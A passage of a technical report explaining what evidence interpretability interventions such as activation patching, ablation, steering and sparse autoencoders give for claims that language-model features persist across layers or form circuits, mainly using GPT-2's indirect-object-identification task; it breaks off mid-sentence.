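# Evidence needed to claim that a feature persists across layers or forms a circuit in language models

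## Features, interventions and four kinds of claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Most current work is on language models, and much of it uses interventions, in which a researcher changes some of the numbers inside the model partway through a run and records what happens to the output. These experiments produce facts about an altered model, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the unaltered one, such as that it carries a piece of information from layer to layer, or that a certain group of its parts does a certain job. Judging whether an experiment supports such a conclusion requires some knowledge of what is inside the model and what the standard interventions do to it.

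### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model with 124 million parameters, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer has several attention heads that work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A further function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

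Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this fact and called the running total the residual stream. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at some token position, $h_0$ for the initial vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention and MLP sublayers of layer $k$ add. Then

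$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

In a model with more than twenty layers, subtracting the formula for layer 10 from the formula for layer 20 gives

$$h_{20} = h_{10} + \sum_{k=11}^{20} (a_k + m_k).$$

The state at layer 20 is the state at layer 10 plus everything that the layers in between have written.

A later layer can remove information that was present at layer 10, even though $h_{10}$ is a term in the sum for layer 20. If layer 15 adds $-x$, where $x$ was part of $h_{10}$, then $x$ is gone by layer 20 and the equation still holds. Elhage and colleagues observed that information stays in its part of the stream until some later layer removes it, and they saw hints of such removal. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a piece of information and adds its negative. The later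 updates also depend on the earlier state, so changing $h_{10}$ changes $a_{11}$, $m_{11}$ and potentially every term after them.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers would like to break these vectors into meaningful parts. The individual entries are poor candidates. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and in the residual stream nothing marks out the coordinate axes as special: one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So researchers look for directions instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

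$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is a direction standing for some property, such as "the next word should be Mary", and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that property is present. The projection $\phi_i^\top h$ gives an estimate of the strength. It is only an estimate, partly because models seem to have more features than dimensions (the superposition hypothesis), and in that case the directions cannot all be at right angles and a reading along one picks up some of the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list properties that models seem to represent in more complicated shapes.

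The word "feature" has no settled definition. Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of a representation a feature and use experiments to determine whether it means anything. A definition close to the second is safer here, because the first includes part of what needs to be proved. In this report, a feature is a direction or small subspace that someone has proposed to stand for a property of the input or of the computation.

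One common source of such proposals is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations from one place in a finished model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models, and reported directions that were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. An SAE has two halves:

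$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry for each direction in a learned dictionary. The function $\sigma$, which in the simplest version sets negative numbers to zero, helps keep most entries at zero. The decoder multiplies each active entry by its direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the results to get $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in $z$.

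That objective rewards accuracy and sparsity, and nothing in it refers to what the model does with the directions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, accordingly treat good reconstruction and recovery of the true underlying structure as separate achievements. Reconstruction is also never perfect, and this matters when someone edits a feature. If a researcher changes $z$ to $z'$ and puts the decoder's new output into the model, the edit also throws away the leftover error $h - \hat h$, and any change in behaviour may come from that loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy, which is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

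$$h' = h + W_d(z' - z).$$

Researchers usually train each SAE on a single layer, so entry 512 in the dictionary for layer 10 has no connection with entry 512 in the dictionary for layer 20. Anyone who wants to match entries across layers has to choose a criterion for doing so.

### An example task

Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification. The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Picking the name that appears only once is enough to get the right answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* as a test case for GPT-2 small, generating sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They proposed a set of attention heads that performs most of the computation for the task.

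Their main measure was the logit difference,

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers the right name. Over 100,000 sentences GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a value of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The absolute probability of the right name averaged only 49%, since the model also gives weight to continuations that are neither name. An advantage of the logit difference is that it ignores those. Any process in the model that raises both names equally, such as one that detects that some name should come next, cancels out.

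### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs, which go as follows for the example task.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves the activations.
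2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a variant in which the answer differs. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but at one chosen place (one attention head's output at the last token, say) the researcher puts in the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that place then runs as usual.

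The question is how far the patch moves the output back towards "Mary". The usual score is

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result completely. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 1.4 in the patched run. The score is then 4.9 divided by 7, or 0.7. It usually falls between 0 and 1, though nothing confines it there: Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, obtained 1.02 from a single attention head in GPT-2 small. The score describes a causal effect, and it does so relative to one choice of prompts, place and measure.

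Copying clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising. Researchers also do the reverse, called noising, where they copy corrupted values into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two methods are not symmetric and can pick out different components.

They also stress that patching only finds the parts of the model that respond to differences between the two prompts. In the example above, both sentences are in English, need a name to complete them, and contain one name twice. The parts of the model that represent those shared facts have much the same activations in both runs, so patching them has little effect, even if the task depends on them heavily. Using a corrupted sentence with three unrelated names, none repeated, would reveal some of those parts.

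Another way to corrupt the prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Patching MLP sublayers under noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark instead, the peak was two to five times weaker. The two methods therefore gave rather different maps of where the model recalls the same facts. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

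### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model does without it. The researcher has to replace that contribution with another value, and there are several options.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as a constant, and zero ablation removes that too.

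Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, one template at a time so that the grammar stayed fixed. Averaging over ordinary sentences from the task would have preserved the information that a name appears twice, because that is true of all of them.

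Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. Noising is a form of resample ablation in which the other input differs in a chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching from another prompt, in part because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal range of activity than other forms of ablation.

Steering adds something instead of replacing what is there. The researcher picks a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, and during the run makes the change

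$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The vector is usually the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses a single pair of prompts, while *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. For the example task, one could take the average activation at the last token over sentences whose answer is "Mary" and subtract the average over sentences whose answer is "John". Adding the result to the residual stream should push the model towards "Mary", if the method works here as it does elsewhere.

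The same value of $\alpha$ can mean a different amount of steering in different papers, depending on how $v$ is scaled and where it is added. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales $v$ to length one and adds it at every token position at layer 40, with an $\alpha = 0$ run as a control. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves $v$ at its natural length and adds it only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

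All these interventions replace an activation $h$ with $h + \Delta h$. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) writes the model's resulting outcome $Y$ as $Y(do(h \leftarrow h + \Delta h))$, a notation borrowed from causal inference. In patching, $\Delta h$ is the saved activation minus the current one. In zero ablation it is $-h$, and in steering it is $\alpha v$. A patch inserts a value that the model produced on some real input, whereas steering with a large enough $\alpha$ can move the activation to a value that no input would produce.

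### Four claims

Papers that report interventions make at least four kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph and sometimes in the same sentence. The examples below assume a model with more than twenty layers doing the task with Mary and John.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Effect | Changing this activation at layer 10 changes the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". |
| Persistence | The feature for "the answer is Mary" persists from layer 10 to layer 20. |
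| Mediation | This feature at layer 20 mediates the effect of the steering vector added at layer 10. |
| Circuit | These heads, connected in this way, form the circuit that chooses between the two names. |

An intervention tests the effect claim directly. With enough prompts and a sensible control, a researcher can observe whether the output changes. The other three claims concern what happens inside the model as it produces the output, and claims about persistence and circuits concern the model running without intervention. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the distinction with refusal, in which a model declines to answer a harmful request. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism.

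Munigety studied the example task by training an SAE on GPT-2 small, and found features that were highly selective for particular names. Ablating one lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 in the direction its selectivity predicted, so the effect claim was true. But when he ablated fifteen such features at once, the model still gave the right name on 98% of test prompts, so most of its success on the task doesn't require them.

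An effect on the output does not show that a feature persists, because the output can change in the same way whether or not the feature survives. A patch at layer 10 might alter a direction that persists until a head uses it at layer 20. Or layer 12 might use the direction, write its result elsewhere in the residual stream, and cancel the original. Finding a second effect at layer 20 does not distinguish these cases, since the activation there could be a different feature computed from the first. Persistence also does not imply an effect, because a direction could persist through every layer without any later component using it.

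Suppose that steering at layer 10 makes the model output "Mary" while a feature at layer 20 rises, and that raising this feature directly also makes the model output "Mary". These results establish two effects and a correlation, but not mediation, because the steering vector could have reached the output by another path and raised the feature as a by-product. To test for mediation, the researcher would have to measure how much of the steering effect remains when the feature is kept from rising.

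The circuit claim requires the most evidence. It is the claim that a specific set of components, connected in a specific way, together perform the task when the model runs normally. An effect at one component doesn't show which others belong in the set, or which of them feed into which. The intervention can also change the mechanism being studied. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are ablated.

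## What activation patching measures

A patching score is the difference between a model's output with the patch and its output without it. Interpretability researchers have borrowed names for such differences from statisticians who study causation. The names distinguish the several quantities that "the effect of this component" can refer to, which can differ completely for the same component in the same model.

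### Total and indirect effects

Let $Y(x)$ be the model's score on input $x$, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and let $M(x)$ be the activation of some component $M$ on that input. Write $Y(x, M(x'))$ for the score when the model processes $x$ but $M$ takes the value it had on another input $x'$. Here $x$ is the base input and $x'$ is the donor. Giving $M$ its own value back changes nothing, so $Y(x, M(x)) = Y(x)$. Then

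$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(x') - Y(x)\,\big],$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs of prompts. The total effect is the change in the score when the whole input changes from $x$ to $x'$. The indirect effect is the change when only $M$ responds to the new input. In the earlier invented example, where a patch moved the logit difference from −3.5 to 1.4 and the clean value was 3.5, the total effect is 7, the indirect effect is 4.9, and the usual score of 0.7 is their ratio.

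A medical researcher can never observe $Y(x, M(x'))$ for a patient, because the patient would have to take a drug while some hormone stayed at its untreated level. In a language model, a researcher can observe it with one extra run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) remarks that causal analysis of networks is almost the opposite of causal analysis elsewhere, because the researcher knows the causal graph down to the last parameter and can intervene at will, but does not know what most of the variables mean.

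Papers also use the terms total, direct and indirect effect in a second way, which causes some confusion. Here the cause is the change to $M$ rather than the change of input, and everything that follows from it is $M$'s total effect. The direct effect is the part that $M$'s own output adds to the logits while every other component keeps its normal value. The rest comes from later components that respond to the change. The same patching result can therefore appear in one paper as a total effect (of the component) and in another as an indirect effect (of the input, through the component).

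### Two toy models

The base prompt in the formula for the indirect effect can be either the corrupted prompt (denoising) or the clean one (noising). Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how much this choice affects the result.

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, that both copy the input, and its output is $Y = A \text{ OR } B$. The input, and therefore the output, is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, so the total effect is 1.

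Denoising A means running the corrupted prompt, where B is 0, and setting A to its clean value of 1. The output is 1 OR 0, which is 1. Without the patch it was 0, so A has an effect of 1, and by the same reasoning so does B. Noising A means running the clean prompt, where B is 1, and setting A to 0. The output is 0 OR 1, which is still 1, so A has an effect of 0, and so does B.

Now let $Y = A \text{ AND } B$. Denoising A gives 1 AND 0, which is 0, the same as without the patch. Noising A gives 0 AND 1, which is 0, where the clean output was 1. The results have reversed. (For noising, the table counts a fall in the output as a positive effect.)

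| Model | Total effect | Denoising A | Denoising B | Noising A | Noising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every case the two component effects add up to 2 or 0, while the total effect is 1. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a component contributes 70% of the total effect, or that the others contribute the remaining 30%.

In Heimersheim and Nanda's summary, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Their hypothetical example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron reads the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies both words, the head, and the neuron. Denoising identifies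 only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves a random word where "Peace" should be. The neuron's clean value already contains the results of everything upstream of it, so successful denoising at a late component shows very little about which earlier components matter.

Patching effects can also be non-additive in real models. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave the language model Pythia-1B prompts containing eight labelled examples. When all eight were labelled "cat", the model answered "cat" even for descriptions of dogs. Liu then patched in attention head outputs from matched prompts with correct labels. Patching the best single head closed 16.7% of the gap to normal behaviour, the best four together closed 87.6%, and the best eight overshot to 129.8%. Liu had ranked the heads by their individual effects, so if those effects simply added, four heads could have closed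 at most 66.8%.

Liu also zeroed the heads that a separate attribution method had picked out, found that the model still favoured "cat", and concluded that the heads were sufficient but not necessary. That conclusion needs some care because only one of the two top heads that Liu names from the attribution method is among the four from the patching experiment. Zeroing the attribution heads also made the model worse on ordinary prompts with balanced labels.

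### Interaction effects

The gates are extreme cases of something that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, find throughout patching research. Four outputs are enough to describe it. In $Y_{-+}$, let the first sign stand for the prompt that the model processes and the second for the prompt that supplies $M$'s value, with $+$ for clean and $-$ for corrupted. Then

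$$\text{denoising effect} = Y_{-+} - Y_{--}, \qquad \text{noising effect} = Y_{++} - Y_{+-},$$

and the difference between them is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = \text{noising} - \text{denoising} = Y_{++} - Y_{+-} - Y_{-+} + Y_{--}.$$

For component A, this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ in the OR model and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ in the AND model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising quantity the pure indirect effect and the noising quantity the natural indirect effect. The statistics literature also uses a second convention, in which the denoising quantity is called the natural indirect effect.

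The total effect is the sum of the denoising effect of $M$, the effect of changing everything except $M$, and the interaction. For A in the OR model, that is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

The interaction arises because $M$'s output is only one term in the residual stream, and later layers apply nonlinear functions to the whole sum. Let $z$ be the stream just after $M$ on the corrupted prompt, $\delta_M$ the change in $M$'s output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything else in the stream at that point, and $\Psi$ the function that the rest of the model applies. Then

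$$\text{INT} = \big[\Psi(z + \delta_B + \delta_M) - \Psi(z + \delta_B)\big] - \big[\Psi(z + \delta_M) - \Psi(z)\big].$$

Both brackets measure the effect of adding $\delta_M$. In the first bracket the rest of the stream has already changed to its clean value, and in the second it hasn't. For a smooth $\Psi$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H \, \delta_B,$$

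where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if the change of prompt doesn't move $M$, if it doesn't move anything else, or if the later layers act linearly over that region. It should also be small when the two prompts produce similar activations.

Their measurements agree with this. For several tasks, they ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small with each method and computed the correlation between the two rankings. On subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the task with Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15, so the two rankings were nearly unrelated.

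Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A method that does well on such models has not been tested on interactions as large as those in GPT-2.

### Interactions in GPT-2

The task with Mary and John is useful for studying interactions because Wang and colleagues had already worked out roles for 26 heads in GPT-2 small, partly by ablating whole groups at once. In their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts.

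The most important name mover, head 9 in layer 9, had a denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294. It ranks first among the model's 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising, so someone who looked only at noising could easily mistake it for a minor contributor.

Denoising misses most of a different group, the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them there, at 19. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, and restoring one of these heads has little effect while the others it depends on keep their corrupted values. These heads have positive interactions, like the components of the AND gate.

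However, the sign of a head's interaction is only a rough guide to what the head does. Two heads that push towards the wrong name also have positive interactions, though they play a very different role. Of four backup heads with negative interactions, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they apparently interact with something other than the heads they were supposed to back up.

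When a researcher patches several components together, further interactions appear between them. For two groups of heads $S$ and $T$,

$$\text{effect}(S \text{ and } T) = \text{effect}(S) + \text{effect}(T) + \text{INT}(S, T).$$

Noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Noising all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. The 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is working but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is noised, which nobody could have predicted from scores for single heads.

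Removing the interaction and ranking heads by what remains does not avoid the problem, because what remains is the denoising effect, which misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to report the interaction as a diagnostic, which requires only one more patched run per prompt pair after the noising experiment. A small value means that the component's effect is much the same whichever of the two prompts the rest of the model is processing. If the value is large, the effect depends on the state of other components, and a search that tests components one at a time may miss parts of the mechanism. They concede that the diagnostic can guide a search over combinations of components but not replace it. They could interpret the values in GPT-2 largely because Wang and colleagues had already done such a search.

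### Self-repair

One kind of interaction, called self-repair, was known well before this. After an ablation, later components change what they do and partly compensate for the damage. Wang and colleagues came across it in 2022 in the form of backup name mover heads. McGrath and colleagues then looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts.

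"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance, its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and the fall in that logit when the layer was ablated. The fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation removes that effect and may also disrupt later layers that rely on the ablated one. In most layers it was smaller, because a later attention layer increased its own contribution and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the model in this study, Chinchilla, was trained without dropout, so that can't be the general explanation.

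Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and to ordinary text from the training data. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that the ablation removed.

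Some self-repair comes from the final normalization step, which most analyses ignore. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, and they doubted that any single explanation could account for all of it.

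Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. The usual picture is of a spare part that switches on when the main part fails. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by weakening a signal gradually. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons per model that carried over half of the effect, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of their signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral between true and false) to −1 (the opposite verdict). A spare part that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the signal dropped below some level, and then rise. The later directions they studied mostly followed a straight line instead:

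$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda.$$

Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. On this account, a direction with a negative slope always opposes the main signal, and ablating the signal only removes that opposition. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well, although Ahmad and colleagues note that another smooth curve might have too. They chose directions that write words like "true" and "false", so the proportions are weak evidence about components in general. They also found that the rescaling effect explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but Ahmad and colleagues used a much narrower task.

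*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of dormant backups and proposes a way to find them. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three main name movers changed the margin between the two names by only 0.28 out of 2.57. Ablating the eight known backups along with them did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measure taken one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar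 damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage.

The two accounts are closer than they look. If a direction has $\text{own} = 0.3$ and $\gamma = -0.3$, it contributes nothing when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.3 when $\lambda = 0$. It looks dormant in the intact model and like a backup that has just switched on after an ablation. One ablation therefore cannot show whether the direction switched on or its contribution changes linearly with $\lambda$. At least one documented backup in GPT-2 small is already active before ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 2 in layer 11 normally hurts the model's performance by 0.36 but improves it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed.

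Compensation can also occur when a component is degraded but still running. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured it in Pythia-410M after storing the weights of certain heads at low precision. However compensation happens, a small effect from noising or ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. Large effects are easier to trust, and because compensation is usually partial, Heimersheim and Nanda expect that ablating or noising an important component will still tend to have a visible effect.

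### Corruption, metric and ablation

Researchers also have to choose a corrupted prompt, a metric and a replacement value, and each choice can change which components look important.

In the clean sentence of the example task, the answer is "Mary", the first name mentioned. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John", the second name mentioned, so both the name and its position change. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" throughout also makes the answer "John", but the answer is still the first name mentioned. A head that carries only the position of the answer could therefore have a large effect with the first corruption and none with the second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that head 5 in layer 5 ranks second in the whole model under noising when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, but drops out of the top 26 when the corrupted prompt swaps the names.

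Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is a worse metric than probability. Suppose the right answer's logit is 2.5 below the wrong answer's, and three components would each raise the difference by 1. Patching any one of them leaves the wrong answer on top, so none seems to matter. If two are already in place, the third seems responsible for the whole correction. The logit difference avoids both problems, but it can make damage look like a partial recovery. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that only damages the model will lower that answer's logit and improve the difference. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake.

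The replacement value matters because a component's activation is rarely centred on zero. If a neuron has the value 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, setting it to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -2$ on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. This is well past the value for false statements, even though the researcher only meant to remove the signal. If the two values were 3 and −3, setting the neuron to 0 would be exactly neutral. Rushing and Nanda found a practical consequence in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. Because of the rescaling of the residual stream, zeroing a head could raise the right token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

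Values from another prompt keep the model closer to its normal range, but the choice of values still affects the score. Liu recovered 98.4% of the gap by patching three attention layers with values from a matched prompt, and 108.1% using values averaged over other prompts. Scores also vary across inputs, so an average can hide much of that variation.

### Pearl's ladder

Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to decide which claims such results justify. Its three rungs cover questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, and evidence from one rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on a higher one. The table gives their full refusal example. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

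| Rung | Question | What an answer licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. |
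| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change to the activation would have caused refusal? | On this run, that change would have caused refusal. | The same change would work on other inputs. |

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second rung, but they leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. A claim of necessity ("without A, the output would have been different") has no definite meaning until someone specifies what stays fixed. In the OR model, the claim is false if B keeps its clean value and true if B is corrupted. One could argue that patching belongs on the third rung, since a researcher can rerun a single prompt with a patch and see exactly what would have happened. But that experiment settles the claim only for the values the other components take under its base prompt.

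Evidence from the right rung is also not enough if several explanations predict the same result. A denoising effect of 1 for A fits the model $Y = A \text{ OR } B$, but it also fits $Y = A$. A noising effect of 0 fits both the OR model and a model that ignores A. Joshi and colleagues call this an identifiability problem. They recommend running both tests as a practical step, and here the second test would distinguish the two models in each example.

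In a pilot study they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method showed. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely, and Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. A more careful report would name the prompts, the place, the direction of the patch and the metric. For the invented patch with a score of 0.7, the sentence that the result supports is this:

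> The patch replaces this head's output at the last token of the corrupted prompt with its output on the clean prompt, and all later components recompute. Over these pairs of prompts, the patch raises the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 4.9.

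## What it means for a feature to persist across layers

To say that a feature persists across layers is to say that a feature at one layer is the same as a feature at a later layer. This claim is about two places in the model, whereas a patching score describes the effect of changing one. The usual evidence is that the two features are similar in some respect. Whether that is enough depends on what the researcher means by "the same feature".

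### Four senses of persistence

Suppose a model with more than twenty layers is doing the task with Mary and John. After layer 10, the residual stream at the last token contains a direction $\phi$ for "John is the repeated name", which later heads use to avoid answering "John". The claim that this feature persists to layer 20 could mean any of four things.

- Directional persistence: the stream after layer 20 still contains about as much of $\phi$.
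- Informational persistence: a researcher can still work out from the stream which name is repeated, for instance with a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations).
- Causal persistence: the feature at layer 20 comes from the feature at layer 10, so removing the earlier one and changing nothing else would weaken or remove the later one.
- Functional persistence: the layers after 20 use the feature for the same purpose, which here is to avoid answering "John".

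If no layer in between alters $\phi$, and heads after layer 20 read it, the feature persists in every sense. If the MLP in layer 14 instead reads $\phi$, cancels it, and writes the same information along an orthogonal direction that those heads read, then the information, the causal link and the purpose persist, but the direction does not.

Or suppose that layer 12 erases $\phi$, and a head in layer 15 copies the information again from the position of the second "John" and writes it along $\phi$. The stream after layer 20 then looks the same as if $\phi$ had never been erased. Yet removing $\phi$ from the last token at layer 10 would have made no difference, because layer 12 erases it anyway.

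Finally, suppose all the heads that use $\phi$ are in layers 11 to 14. No later layer removes it, so it stays in the residual stream, but nothing reads it after layer 14.

| Case | Directional | Informational | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried unchanged | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotated | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Recomputed from another token | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Kept but no longer read | yes | yes | yes | no |

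Any two of the four senses differ in at least one row. Informational persistence holds in every row, but it would fail if layer 14 reduced "John is the repeated name" to "some name is repeated". The later feature would still come from the earlier one, but it would not indicate which name was repeated.

Informational persistence is the least demanding sense of persistence, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) grades claims about features on a scale from presence in the representation to an explanation of the network's computation, and places a successful probe near the bottom.

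### Similarity between directions

Most comparisons start from SAEs trained on two different layers. Let $d_i^{(A)}$ be the decoder direction of feature $i$ at layer $A$, and $d_j^{(B)}$ that of feature $j$ at layer $B$. Their decoder cosine is

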